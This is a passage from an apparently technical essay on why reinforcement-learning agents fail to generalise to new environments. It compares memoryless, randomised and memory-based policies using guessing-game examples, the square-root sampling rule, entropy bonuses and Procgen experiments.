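The same thing happens however unlikely B is. If its probability is ε, always switching averages 1 − (c + 1)ε per step, which is negative whenever the loss c is greater than 1/ε − 1, or 99 in the example. The average falls without limit as c grows.

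The last row of the table shows that this is not an argument for randomness. A policy that switches with probability q averages −q, so random choice beats constant switching only because it switches half as often. The best memoryless policy is deterministic and never switches. The mistake is planning for the most likely environment and ignoring what happens in the other one.

Ghosh and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a robot must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. During training the robot learns to read every map perfectly. Using maps then scores higher than peeking, so the robot comes to rely on them. If it reads only 80% of the maps in new zoos correctly, it would do better to peek.

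The best choice may even be one that is not optimal in any single environment. In another example, A and B are equally likely and there are two ways to switch. The first gives a reward of 1 in A and −2 in B, while the second does the reverse. Each averages −0.5 per step, so the best memoryless policy is to stay, which gives a reward of 0, although staying is not optimal in either environment. A vote between the optimal policies for each environment would therefore never select it.

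### Three separate faults

These examples involve three faults that are easy to confuse. The training objective may be wrong because it rewards success in the training contexts or in one assumed environment, instead of average success over the posterior. The policy may also lack randomness, memory, or both. A designer can see how much each fault hurts performance by correcting them one at a time.

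The next table gives expected returns for the new picture in the guessing game, with beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and for the first stay-or-switch example. The guessing game uses γ = 1, and the stay-or-switch example uses γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Guessing game | Stay or switch |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the likeliest case | −6 | −10 |
| Best deterministic, memoryless policy for the posterior | −6 | 0 |
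| Best randomised, memoryless policy for the posterior | about −1.6 | 0 |
| Best policy with memory for the posterior | −0.4 | 7.9 |

In the guessing game, correcting the objective alone does not help an agent that must give the same answer every time. It should still answer "coat", since "shirt" would average 16 errors and "pullover" 18. Choosing answers at random helps a great deal, and the best memoryless policy draws labels in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. Memory helps even more.

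In the stay-or-switch example, correcting the objective raises the agent's return from −10 to 0, and randomising its actions does not raise it further. Memory helps again, because an agent that switches once can tell from the reward which environment it is in. The first switch has an expected reward of −1. The agent then keeps switching in A and always stays in B, earning 0.99 per step on average. Its expected return is −1 + 0.9 × 0.99/0.1 = 7.91.

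The distinction also helps in judging proposed remedies, which may not address all three faults. LEEP, the training method that Ghosh and colleagues derive from the epistemic POMDP, addresses the objective and allows randomness, but its policy has no memory.

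## What randomised policies gain and lose

A memoryless policy can avoid repeating the same error forever if it chooses its actions at random. Whether randomness helps depends on when the agent makes the random choice.

### Once per episode or afresh at every step

Take the agent that gives "coat" a probability of 0.7, "shirt" 0.2 and "pullover" 0.1. It could draw one label with those odds at the start of the episode and name it at every step. With the 20-guess limit, always naming "coat" averages 6 errors, "shirt" 16 and "pullover" 18, so the draw averages

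0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.1 × 18 = 9.2 errors,

which is worse than simply always naming "coat". The same holds in any environment, known or unknown. If the agent picks policy πᵢ with probability wᵢ and follows it for the whole episode, its expected return is Σ wᵢ J(πᵢ). A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the agent would do at least as well by always following the best of the policies. An agent that picks one member of an ensemble at the start of each episode is in this position.

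If the agent instead draws a new label at every step, with the same odds, it averages about 1.9 errors, because a bad draw affects one guess rather than the whole episode. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, use the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. Someone who always looks in the left jar may never find it. Someone who tosses a coin once and sticks with that jar still has a 50% chance of never finding it, but someone who tosses before every look finds it after two looks on average.

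The classical proof that randomness can't help does not cover this case, because it assumes the agent can act optimally after any action. A memoryless agent facing a hidden label has to use the same probabilities after each failure. If it names the true label with probability q at each step, it makes 1/q − 1 wrong guesses on average, which is 0 at q = 1, 1 at q = 0.5 and 9 at q = 0.1, and grows without limit as q approaches 0. When either of two labels could be true, splitting the probability between them therefore leads to far fewer wrong guesses on average than always naming the same one.

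Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that the benefit of randomising can be arbitrarily large. Their example has two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent in place. The rewarding action differs between the states. A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action, so it receives R at most once and −R at every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its return is at best 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin at each step gives an expected return of 0, and an agent that could see the state would get 10. The coin's advantage over the deterministic policy and its shortfall against the agent that sees the state are both proportional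 to R.

Alternating between the two actions does better than flipping a coin. At worst, the agent starts on the wrong action, loses 1 and then earns 1 at every later step, for a return of 8. Singh and colleagues exclude such policies because keeping track of time is a form of memory.

A deterministic policy that knows the step number can always match a randomised, memoryless one. The agent could make all its random draws before the episode begins, one for every combination of state and step. Each complete set of draws is a deterministic policy that depends on the state and the step, so the randomised policy amounts to picking one of these policies at random at the start of the episode. By the averaging argument, at least one of them does as well as the randomised policy. Fresh randomness is therefore useful only to an agent that can't count its steps.

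*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) shows the same pattern in a grid of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. The agent doesn't know which cell it is in unless it takes a special action to test its coordinates. If it always moves right, it can get stuck at the top right, and if it always moves down, it can get stuck at the bottom left. An agent that picks one of these two moves at random at each step eventually reaches the goal from any cell. For a range of values of the reward attached to testing, the best memoryless policy is randomised.

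Kohler and colleagues nevertheless wanted a deterministic policy, because they were looking for decision trees that people can read and they consider how to interpret a randomised policy an open problem. That choice lowers return and makes training harder. Finding the best deterministic, memoryless policy under partial observation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. In their tests, Q-learning found this policy about 3% of the time, whereas it found the optimal policy 50% of the time when the agent could see the full state.

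### The square-root rule

For the guessing game it is possible to work out the best random policy exactly. Let p(y) be the agent's belief that the label is y, and let π(y) be the probability with which it names y at each step. Ignore the 20-guess limit for now. If the true label is y, the agent makes exactly t wrong guesses with probability (1 − π(y))ᵗ π(y). Averaging the discounted penalties over t, and then over the agent's beliefs, gives the formula that Ghosh and colleagues derive for the expected return:

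J(π) = −Σ p(y) (1 − π(y)) / (1 − γ(1 − π(y))).

At γ = 1 this is minus the expected number of errors, which is

Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1.

Suppose the agent moves a tiny amount of probability δ from "coat" to "shirt". The term for "coat" grows by about δ p(coat)/π(coat)², and the term for "shirt" shrinks by about δ p(shirt)/π(shirt)². Under the best policy these changes must cancel, since otherwise a small shift in one direction would reduce the expected errors. The ratio p(y)/π(y)² is therefore the same for every label, so π(y) is proportional to √p(y). The expected number of errors is then (Σ √p(y))² − 1.

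The square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are about 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316. Dividing each by their sum, 1.600, gives guessing probabilities of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The expected number of errors is 1.600² − 1 = 1.56, and the 20-guess limit lowers it by less than 0.01.

| Policy | Errors if a coat | Errors if a shirt | Errors if a pullover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "coat" | 0 | No limit | No limit | No limit (6 with at most 20 guesses) |
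| The three labels with equal odds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| In proportion to belief | 0.43 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| In proportion to the square root of belief | 0.91 | 2.58 | 4.06 | 1.56 |
| Process of elimination | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |

Guessing in proportion to belief is no better than giving the three labels equal odds. Each label adds p(y)/p(y) = 1 to the sum, so the average is always the number of labels minus one, whatever the beliefs are. The agent finds coats quickly, but when the garment is not a coat, it still guesses "coat" 70% of the time. The square-root rule moves some of those guesses to the less likely labels.

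The table also shows that a randomised policy does worse in the most likely case. The garment is a coat 70% of the time, and in those episodes an agent that always names "coat" makes no errors, while one that follows the square-root rule makes almost one error on average. In return, the randomised policy avoids a much larger loss in the unlikely cases.

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) derives the same rule for security checks. It considers a population containing one wrongdoer, where the authorities have estimated each person's probability of being that wrongdoer. An all-powerful authority could find the wrongdoer by elimination, screening each person once, starting with the most suspicious. A checkpoint that keeps no record of whom it has cleared will screen some people repeatedly. Press showed that such a checkpoint should screen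 people in proportion to the square root of their probability. Screening in direct proportion needs as many checks on average as picking people uniformly, because it keeps returning to the same innocent people.

He also compared sampling without records to working through the list. If everyone in a large group is equally suspect, sampling needs about twice as many checks. The ratio is larger for some other distributions. If each person's probability is inversely proportional to the square of their rank on the list, the ratio is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N for a population of N, or about 14 for a million people. In the guessing game with three labels, sampling takes an average of 2.56 guesses, including the correct one, compared with 1.4 for working through the list.

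Memory gives less of an advantage over random sampling when a check can miss the culprit, because even the best ordered plan then has to check people more than once. If screening recognises the culprit only with probability s, the best sampling probabilities are proportional to √(p/s), where p is the prior probability that a person is the culprit. For the same p, people who are harder to recognise are therefore checked more often. Memory is most useful in the guessing game, where a single failure rules out a label for certain.

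### When a fixed guess is the best memoryless policy

Discounting makes long runs of errors less costly and so weakens the case for randomness. Differentiating the formula for J(π) with respect to π(y) gives a slope of

p(y) / (1 − γ + γπ(y))².

This is the gain from putting slightly more probability on label y. It falls as π(y) rises, so the return is concave in the guessing probabilities. A policy is therefore optimal if no small shift of probability between labels improves it.

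Consider the policy that always names the most likely label, whose belief is p₁. The slope for that label, at π = 1, is p₁. For the second most likely label, with belief p₂ and π = 0, the slope is p₂/(1 − γ)². Moving probability to the second label helps only if its slope is larger. The best memoryless policy is therefore deterministic exactly when

p₂/p₁ ≤ (1 − γ)².

At γ = 0 the right-hand side is 1, so the agent should always name its first choice, as in ordinary classification. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.01, so the agent should always name its first choice only if that choice is at least 100 times as likely as the second. At γ = 0.99 the required ratio is 10,000. In the limit as γ approaches 1, any doubt makes some randomness worthwhile.

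For beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ratio p₂/p₁ is about 0.286, and the deterministic policy is best for γ up to about 0.47. Just above that point, randomness helps very little. At γ = 0.5, the best memoryless policy names "coat" 95.5% of the time, "shirt" 4.5% and "pullover" never, and it improves on always naming "coat" by only 0.002 points. At γ = 0.9, the best memoryless policy names them with probabilities of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, and its expected loss is 1.26 points, compared with 3 for always naming "coat".

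A limit on the number of guesses has a similar effect. With γ = 1 and at most N guesses, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2/(N(N + 1)). With one guess the threshold is 1, so the best policy is always deterministic. With 20 guesses the threshold is 1/210, so the agent should stick to its first choice only if that choice is at least 210 times as likely as the second.

### When an entropy bonus gives the right randomness

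Designers who want a randomised policy usually add an entropy bonus, which can produce exactly the square-root rule. Suppose an agent makes a single choice and receives a reward r(y) for choosing y, plus the entropy of its choice as a bonus. Its best policy picks y with probability proportional to e^r(y). If r(y) is half the natural logarithm of the belief p(y), this probability is proportional to √p(y). For the three labels, the rewards would be −0.18, −0.80 and −1.15.

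Eysenbach and Levine proved a more general version. In their setting, an agent attempts a task repeatedly until the sequence of states and actions it produces matches a hidden target. They compare it to a doctor who tries another treatment each time a patient with an unknown illness returns. The agent uses the same policy at every attempt, so it needs 1/π(target) attempts on average. The best policy produces each sequence with a probability proportional to the square root of the agent's belief that it is the target. If some policy can achieve those probabilities, there is a reward function for which training with an entropy bonus finds that policy.

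The proof shows that the reward function exists but gives an explicit formula only for tasks in which success depends on the last state and action. In those tasks, the reward is half the logarithm of the belief, given on the last step. Eysenbach and Levine tested the one-choice case on ten randomly generated problems with five options each, using rewards of half the log belief plus random noise. The agent's policy converged to the best one. This confirms the mathematics, but they had built the correct beliefs into the rewards. A real agent's reward measures success at the task and doesn't contain those beliefs.

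Ghosh and colleagues state the result in the opposite direction. For any rewards r(y), the entropy bonus produces the best memoryless policy for an agent whose beliefs are proportional to e^(2r(y)). An entropy bonus is thus always right for some set of beliefs, but the agent being trained may not hold them.

In a one-guess version of the image task, the right label gives a reward of 0 and each of the nine wrong labels gives −1. With the entropy bonus at full weight, the agent names the right label only 23% of the time. That would be the best policy for an agent that gave the label a 45% chance of being right, but the training objective favours it even on pictures whose labels the agent has seen many times. With the weight reduced to 0.1, the policy suits an agent that gave the label about a one in 54 million chance of being wrong, which is far too confident for an unclear new picture. The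 network may act more randomly on unfamiliar pictures because its outputs there are less decisive, but the bonus doesn't make the amount of randomness match the agent's actual doubt.

Rahme gives an example in which the amount of randomness is unrelated to doubt. An agent can travel from A to B by going up, where there is one route, or down, where there are 99 equally good routes. A method that takes entropy into account goes down 99 times as often as up. The agent knows that every route works, and its choice reflects only the number of routes in each direction.

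Randomness also helps against an opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always picks rock is easy to beat. Eysenbach and Levine prove that training with an entropy bonus is equivalent to preparing for the worst case when an adversary can choose the reward function from a particular set. This reason for using the bonus is separate from uncertainty about the test environment, since no adversary chooses an unfamiliar maze to exploit the agent.

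### When noise makes things worse

Even in a task that needs randomness, adding it in every state can make a policy perform very badly. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a tree-shaped environment. The agent starts at the top and turns left or right at each level. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the bottom row, and the agent isn't told which. If it reaches the bottom row anywhere else, it goes back to the top and tries again.

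A deterministic, memoryless policy takes the same path on every pass, so at best it reaches the goal on the first pass half of the time and otherwise never reaches it. The best memoryless policy goes left or right at the top with equal probability, then keeps turning the same way. It needs no memory for this, because its position in the tree shows which way it went. Each pass succeeds with probability 1/2, so it takes two passes on average to reach the goal.

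Suppose the agent also has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at every level below the first, and that a single wrong turn makes a pass fail. In a tree with 20 levels of choices, a pass succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.068, so the agent needs about 15 passes on average. With 50 levels it needs about 350. An agent that chooses at random at every level needs an average of 2²⁰ passes in the 20-level tree, or just over a million.

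The formal result covers any policy that keeps at least a fixed amount of randomness in every state. In a deep enough tree, such a policy's advantage over acting completely at random is an arbitrarily small fraction of the best memoryless policy's advantage. The agent is uncertain only about the first decision, so randomness at any other level can only hurt. By the same reasoning, a good memoryless agent would follow a fixed route in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random in mazes where it is less confident. A uniform amount of noise would cause too much exploration in the familiar mazes or too little in the others.

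### Experiments with noise in training

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known early evidence that noise can improve generalisation. It introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. Agents trained on 500 levels solved about 99% of those levels but only about 80% of new ones.

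Cobbe and colleagues then tried two ways of adding randomness. In one, the training program had a probability ε at each step of replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. In the other, they raised the entropy bonus above its usual weight of 0.01. They doubled the length of training because the agents learned more slowly. Both methods improved results on new levels by similar amounts, and by more than any of the more conventional remedies they tested, such as altering the images or penalising large network weights.

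These results fit the argument for randomised policies, but they could have other explanations. Random actions during training also take the agent to places it would not otherwise visit, so it may learn more about the game and end up with a better policy even without randomness at test time. The experiment did not separate this effect from the benefit of escaping repeated errors on new levels. The researchers also had little success combining noise with the other remedies, for reasons they could not identify, and they expected its effect to vary a lot between environments. They cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues on grid mazes, in which random starting positions and randomly repeated actions often failed to stop agents from memorising the training levels.

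### Sampled and greedy actions on new levels

A more direct test is to train one network and run it in two ways. The agent can sample each action from the network's probabilities, or always take the most probable action, which makes the policy deterministic. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, did this for eight Procgen games and also measured the score of an agent that acted at random on the same levels.

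Readers of other papers need to know whether a test score comes from a randomised policy or its deterministic version. Keshari inspected the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. All 11 that tested agents on new levels sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, so those agents' test scores describe randomised policies. Nine of the 11 did this without an explicit setting in the code that runs the test. By contrast, Eysenbach and Levine remark that many papers train a randomised policy with an entropy bonus and then evaluate its deterministic version.

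Each agent in the main comparison trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. For each game, the table gives the average score of six trained agents on 100 new levels. Scores are not comparable between games.

| Game | Random buttons | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
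| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

Sampling was clearly better in Miner, CoinRun and Heist. In Miner, the network scored five times as much as random play with sampling and about half as much without it. The deterministic version was better in FruitBot and BossFight, and the differences in the other three games were within the noise. The reward in Heist is either 0 or 10 per level, so the scores correspond to success rates of about 32% for random play, 29% for sampling and 5% for the deterministic version.

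Keshari plausibly suggests that deterministic agents can score below chance because they repeat failed sequences of moves. Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing in a given game. If a network splits the probability of moving left among three equivalent actions, the most probable single action may be one that does something else. To check this, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable move. The deterministic agents did no better, and in Miner and Heist they still scored below random play. This is evidence against the second explanation, but it doesn't prove that repetition was the cause.

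Sampling actions also helped on the training levels, and by more points than on new levels. Adding the reported gaps between training and test scores to the figures in the table gives the Miner agents a training score of about 7.5 when they sampled and 1.2 when they did not. In Heist the figures were 4.4 and 1.2. The deterministic versions therefore failed even on levels the agents had practised on. If unfamiliar levels were the main problem, sampling should have helped more on the new ones. These agents had trained only briefly, so the most probable action in a state was often only slightly ahead of the others. The results are good evidence that random choice can greatly improve a half-trained policy, but weaker evidence about whether it helps a well-trained one in a new environment.

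Keshari trained some agents for longer (25 million steps), with more copies of the game running in parallel. In Heist, the score with sampled actions rose to 6.94 on training levels, about twice that of random play. On new levels, the deterministic policy still scored lower than random play. Sampling raised the score to 3.00, no better than the 3.15 from random play.

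## What policies with memory gain and lose

Randomness stops a memoryless agent from repeating one error forever, but the agent still wastes guesses on labels that have already failed. An agent that remembers its failures can avoid those guesses, and in the guessing game its best policy is process of elimination.

### Why process of elimination is optimal

Ghosh and colleagues prove this for a picture whose label is y with probability p(y). With memory, randomising can't raise the average return, so only deterministic policies need to be compared. Repeating a failed guess only adds an error, so the policy should never do it. Until it succeeds, the agent learns only that its latest guess was wrong. Each remaining policy is therefore an order in which to try the labels.

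Let T(y) be the number of labels that come before y in that order. If y is the true label, the agent makes T(y) wrong guesses. Averaging the discounted penalties over the agent's beliefs gives the expected return

J = −(1 − Σ p(y) γ^T(y)) / (1 − γ).

The best order maximises Σ p(y) γ^T(y), which multiplies each probability by one of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. By the rearrangement inequality, this sum is largest when higher probabilities get higher weights.

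A swap shows why. Suppose that i labels come before label a, that j labels come before label b, and that a comes first although b is more likely. Exchanging them raises the sum by

(p(b) − p(a)) (γⁱ − γʲ),

which is positive for any γ between 0 and 1. Every order except most-likely-first contains such a pair, so every other order can be improved. At γ = 1 the same swap removes (p(b) − p(a))(j − i) errors on average. With beliefs of 0.7 for "coat", 0.2 for "shirt" and 0.1 for "pullover", trying "shirt" first and "coat" second averages 0.9 errors. Exchanging the two saves 0.5 × 1 and leaves 0.4.

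The best order for guessing the labels is the same for every γ, whereas the best memoryless policy changes with γ. The order depends only on how the labels rank by probability, so an agent that ranks them correctly can be badly overconfident and still guess optimally. Suppose it assigns the three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 when the true frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Process of elimination still averages 0.4 errors. With no limit on guesses, a memoryless agent that applies the square-root rule to the same mistaken beliefs would average about 3.4 errors, compared with 1.56 if its beliefs were correct.

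### How little memory the game needs

Most of the gain comes from a single bit of memory, which records whether the agent has already made its first guess.

| Policy | What the agent must know | Average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule at every step | Nothing about the past | 1.56 |
| "Coat", then any of the three labels with equal odds | Whether this is the first guess | 0.9 |
| "Coat", then "shirt" 59% and "pullover" 41% of the time | Whether this is the first guess | 0.58 |
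| "Coat", "shirt", "pullover" | The step number, or which labels have failed | 0.4 |

The odds in the third row come from applying the square-root rule to the beliefs that remain after "coat" has failed. The second row is a less random version of the random variant that Ghosh and colleagues tested. Their variant drew from all ten labels after the first error. It would average about 2.6 errors here, because most of its later guesses would be labels the agent has already ruled out.

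Process of elimination requires only a clock, so the policy in the last row can be both deterministic and Markov, if a Markov policy's action may depend on the time step. Determinism alone would do no harm, but the DQN agent's policy is also stationary, which makes the agent repeat itself.

Knowing only the step number is no longer enough when a wrong guess reveals more than that it was wrong. Suppose there are seven equally likely labels in alphabetical order, and each wrong guess reveals whether the true label comes earlier or later. An agent that knows only the step number has to fix the order of its guesses in advance, and it averages three errors. An agent that uses the hints can guess the middle remaining label each time, so it averages about 1.4 errors and never makes more than two.

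### The belief as memory

An agent does not have to store everything it has seen and done, which could take a lot of storage in a longer task. Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, restate a standard result that they credit to Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). If two histories lead to the same probabilities for the hidden state, they have the same value, and some optimal policy acts the same way after both.

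In the epistemic POMDP, only the identity of the environment M is hidden. The agent therefore needs the current state s and its belief b(M), which is the probability it gives to each environment. After it takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the new belief is

b′(M) ∝ b(M) P_M(s′, r | s, a),

where the last factor is the probability that M gives to what just happened. In the guessing game, after a failed "coat", that factor is 0 for every environment that labels the picture "coat" and 1 for the rest.

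The agent predicts the next state and reward by averaging the predictions for each environment, weighted by b, and nothing else in the history affects the result. The pair (s, b) is the hyper-state of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, so against a fixed prior some deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the belief is optimal. The best memoryless policy in the guessing game is random only because it cannot use the belief, and it performs worse than the best policy that can.

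The order of events also does not affect the belief, provided the environment stays fixed for the episode, because the update multiplies by the same factors in any order. *MATE* (Hwang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds a memory on this fact, using a network that turns each transition into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. The network performed about as well as standard sequence models across a range of benchmarks, and it avoids the growing computation per step of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

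Conversely, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that an agent needs memory under some conditions. If two environments look the same at some point but require incompatible actions there, any policy that is close to optimal in both must reach that point with different memory contents in each. In the stay-or-switch example, the agent sees the same thing in A and B after one switch, but it should keep switching in A and stop in B.

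### Worst-case scoring

The argument for determinism depends on having a prior. A designer without one might instead judge a policy by its average number of errors on the label for which that average is highest.

With ten labels, an agent that tries them in a fixed order makes nine errors if the true label comes last. An agent that shuffles the labels before each episode makes 4.5 errors on average, whichever label is true. No policy, random or not, can guarantee a lower average for every label, because if the true label were drawn uniformly at random, every order would average (0 + 1 + … + 9)/10 = 4.5 errors.

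Randomness is still useful here when the agent has memory, and the two work together. With no limit on guesses, an agent that guesses uniformly without remembering its failures averages nine errors whichever label is correct, as many as a fixed order makes in its worst case.

Shuffling leads to more errors when the agent's beliefs are good. With beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, trying the three labels in a random order averages one error, compared with 0.4 when the agent tries them from most to least likely. Shuffling protects against an opponent only if the opponent has to choose the label before seeing the order.

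### Paying for information

In the guessing game, the agent learns from each failure without having to explore deliberately, because the guess most likely to be right is also the best one to try first. In other problems, the agent may have to accept an expected loss to find out which environment it is in.

Ghosh and colleagues' example with three actions can illustrate this, although they use it only to study memoryless policies. "Switch 1" gives a reward of 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, "switch 2" does the reverse, and the two environments are equally likely. The best memoryless policy always stays, which earns 0 in both.

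An agent with memory can try "switch 1" once and look at the reward. If it gets 1, it is in A and should keep using "switch 1", for a total of 10 at γ = 0.9. If it gets −2, it is in B and should use "switch 2" from then on, for a total of −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The average is 8.5, compared with 10 for an agent that knew the environment from the start.

The first move loses 0.5 on average, so it is worth making only if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. The condition is −0.5 + γ/(1 − γ) > 0, which holds when γ is above 1/3. If the wrong switch lost c instead of 2, the first move would be worthwhile at γ = 0.9 only for c below 19. For larger c, even an agent with perfect memory should stay. If a wrong first move ended the episode, the agent could not use what it had learned.

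In the original example, the best memoryless policy uses an action that is optimal in neither environment. The agent with memory has no use for that action, but it would use another such action if we added a fourth one, "inspect", which gives a reward of −0.1 and reveals the environment. An agent that doesn't know its environment should inspect first, since this returns −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9, compared with 8.5 without inspecting. An agent that already knew its environment would never inspect, so combining the policies that are optimal in A and in B would never produce this action.

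Ghosh and colleagues describe a robotic zookeeper looking for otters, and compare relying on the map, which the robot may misread in a new zoo, with peeking through all the windows. A robot with memory can combine the two by going to the enclosure the map seems to show, looking in, and crossing it off if there are no otters.

Suppose the zoo has ten enclosures and the robot reads 80% of new maps correctly. When it misreads one, the otters are equally likely to be in any of the other nine enclosures. Suppose also that a look through the right window always reveals them. If the robot ignored the map, it would look through 5.5 windows on average. If it starts with the enclosure it thinks the map shows, it needs one look 80% of the time and six on average otherwise. That averages two looks overall, so the map is still useful even though the robot sometimes misreads it.

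### Why good policies with memory are hard to find

These examples are small enough to solve by hand. Larger ones quickly become unmanageable because a policy with memory must specify what to do for every history or belief. Ten actions with two possible outcomes each produce 3.2 million histories in just five steps. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that solving POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-hard, even with a limited number of steps. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of storage, and no known method is fast on all such problems. MDPs are far easier because standard methods solve them in time that grows moderately with the number of states.

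Ghosh and colleagues describe exact Bayes-optimal learning as intractable in all but the simplest problems. The guessing game is one of the exceptions. The agent's full belief covers every possible labelling function, but the agent needs only a ranking of ten labels for the picture on the screen, which an ordinary classifier can supply.

Training a recurrent network avoids the exact calculation, but access to the past is no guarantee that the network will use it. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) compares PPO agents that saw only the latest observation with agents that saw the last 32. Policies with memory could in principle have reached a lower cost than any memoryless policy. The agents differed very little, however, as their median costs over five training runs show (lower is better):

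| Training setting λ | Latest observation only | Last 32 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

λ controls how much the agent learns from long runs of actual rewards rather than from its own estimates of future rewards. Changing λ had a much larger effect than adding memory, and the best median, 0.2251, came from a memoryless agent with λ = 1. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* sums this up as "Input memory is not used memory". The benefit of showing the agent past observations depended on the implementation, so the result is a warning about one common way of adding memory and doesn't show that adding memory never works.

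Even with memory, an agent that makes no mistakes during training gets no practice at recovering from them, which makes generalisation harder.

### Recognising the training levels

Memory can also do harm, because an agent can use it to identify which training level it is in and replay a memorised solution. Bertran and colleagues model a training level as a fixed rule under which the same sequence of actions always produces the same observations and rewards. They compare replaying memorised solutions to speedrunning, in which a player who knows a game by heart takes a running jump without checking what is on the other side. The agent may recognise a level by its background, or by a detail such as being the only one with two enemies before the first platform.

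They prove that acting on the belief an agent needs for new levels may be suboptimal on a finite training set, where the agent does better by identifying the exact level. Conversely, the policy that scores best in training may be suboptimal in general. Ordinary training therefore pushes an agent to use its memory to identify training levels rather than to form the belief it needs for new ones.

They tested this on CoinRun with recurrent agents, which trained for 256 million frames. One agent had 500 training levels, while another had an unlimited supply. Reaching the coin pays 10, so the scores convert directly into success rates:

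| Agent's training levels | Success on the 500 levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97.4% | 74.7% |
| Unlimited | 91.4% | 90.5% |

The agent that generalised well did worse on the 500 levels than the one that had trained on them. It also took an average of 4.65 more frames to reach the coin on those levels, in episodes of about 45 to 50 frames, though the difference varied a lot between levels. Both results fit the speedrunning account. They don't show how much of the problem came from memory, because every agent compared had memory, and a memoryless network can recognise some levels from the background alone.

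Bertran and colleagues also give a bound on the expected gap between training and test return. If returns lie between −C/2 and C/2 and the agent trains on n levels, the gap is at most

√(2C² I / n),

where I is the mutual information between the policy and its training levels, a measure of how much the policy reveals about them. If I stays the same, four times as many levels halve the bound. An agent that memorises every new level loses some of this benefit, because I grows along with n.

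In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) hid the walls and the goal in Procgen's Maze game, so the agent saw only its own position. It could detect a wall by trying to move and seeing that its position hadn't changed. A recurrent policy trained on 128 such mazes solved 85% of them, but on new mazes it did no better than the random policy it had started from.

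The agent's method was sensible for the mazes it had trained on. In principle, seven well-chosen yes-or-no tests can separate 128 mazes, since 2⁷ = 128, and the agent can then follow a memorised route. But the agent had learned to act as if the 128 training mazes were the only ones possible, so it could not identify a new maze by elimination, because the new maze was not among the candidates. Memory brings a policy closer to optimal for the distribution of environments it trained on, and how much it helps at test time depends on how well that distribution covers the new ones.

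Hiding the walls makes the problem extreme, but memory did not help on new mazes in the normal Maze game either. Zisselman and colleagues found that PPO with a recurrent memory, trained on 200 levels, solved 95% of the training mazes and 54% of new ones, compared with 91% and 56% without memory. The difference on new mazes is within the variation between runs. In Jumper, another Procgen game, adding memory lowered performance with 200 training levels, and in Miner it made little difference.

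### When memory carries over to new environments

The same recurrent memory was useful when Zisselman and colleagues changed the objective. They ignored the game's own reward and instead rewarded agents for visiting places unlike those they had already seen in the episode. In Maze, memory was vital for this regardless of the number of training levels, and agents with memory achieved over 90% of the score of a hand-written program that explores by following the wall. Their exploration score was only 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the 200 training mazes, compared with a 38.8% drop for memoryless agents trained to reach the goal.

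A plausible reason is that an exploring agent needs to remember where it has already been, which helps in any maze, and gains little from knowing which training maze it is in. A goal-seeking agent, by contrast, can benefit directly from recognising the maze, because the goal in a given training maze is always in the same place.

Memory helped agents cope with unfamiliar physics in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025). The agents controlled a simulated walker, cheetah or quadruped. They trained on data in which the mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times the usual values, and were then tested at 1.0 and 2.0 times the usual values without being told of the change. Agents with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent memory, did about as well as or better than the alternatives in all six test settings.

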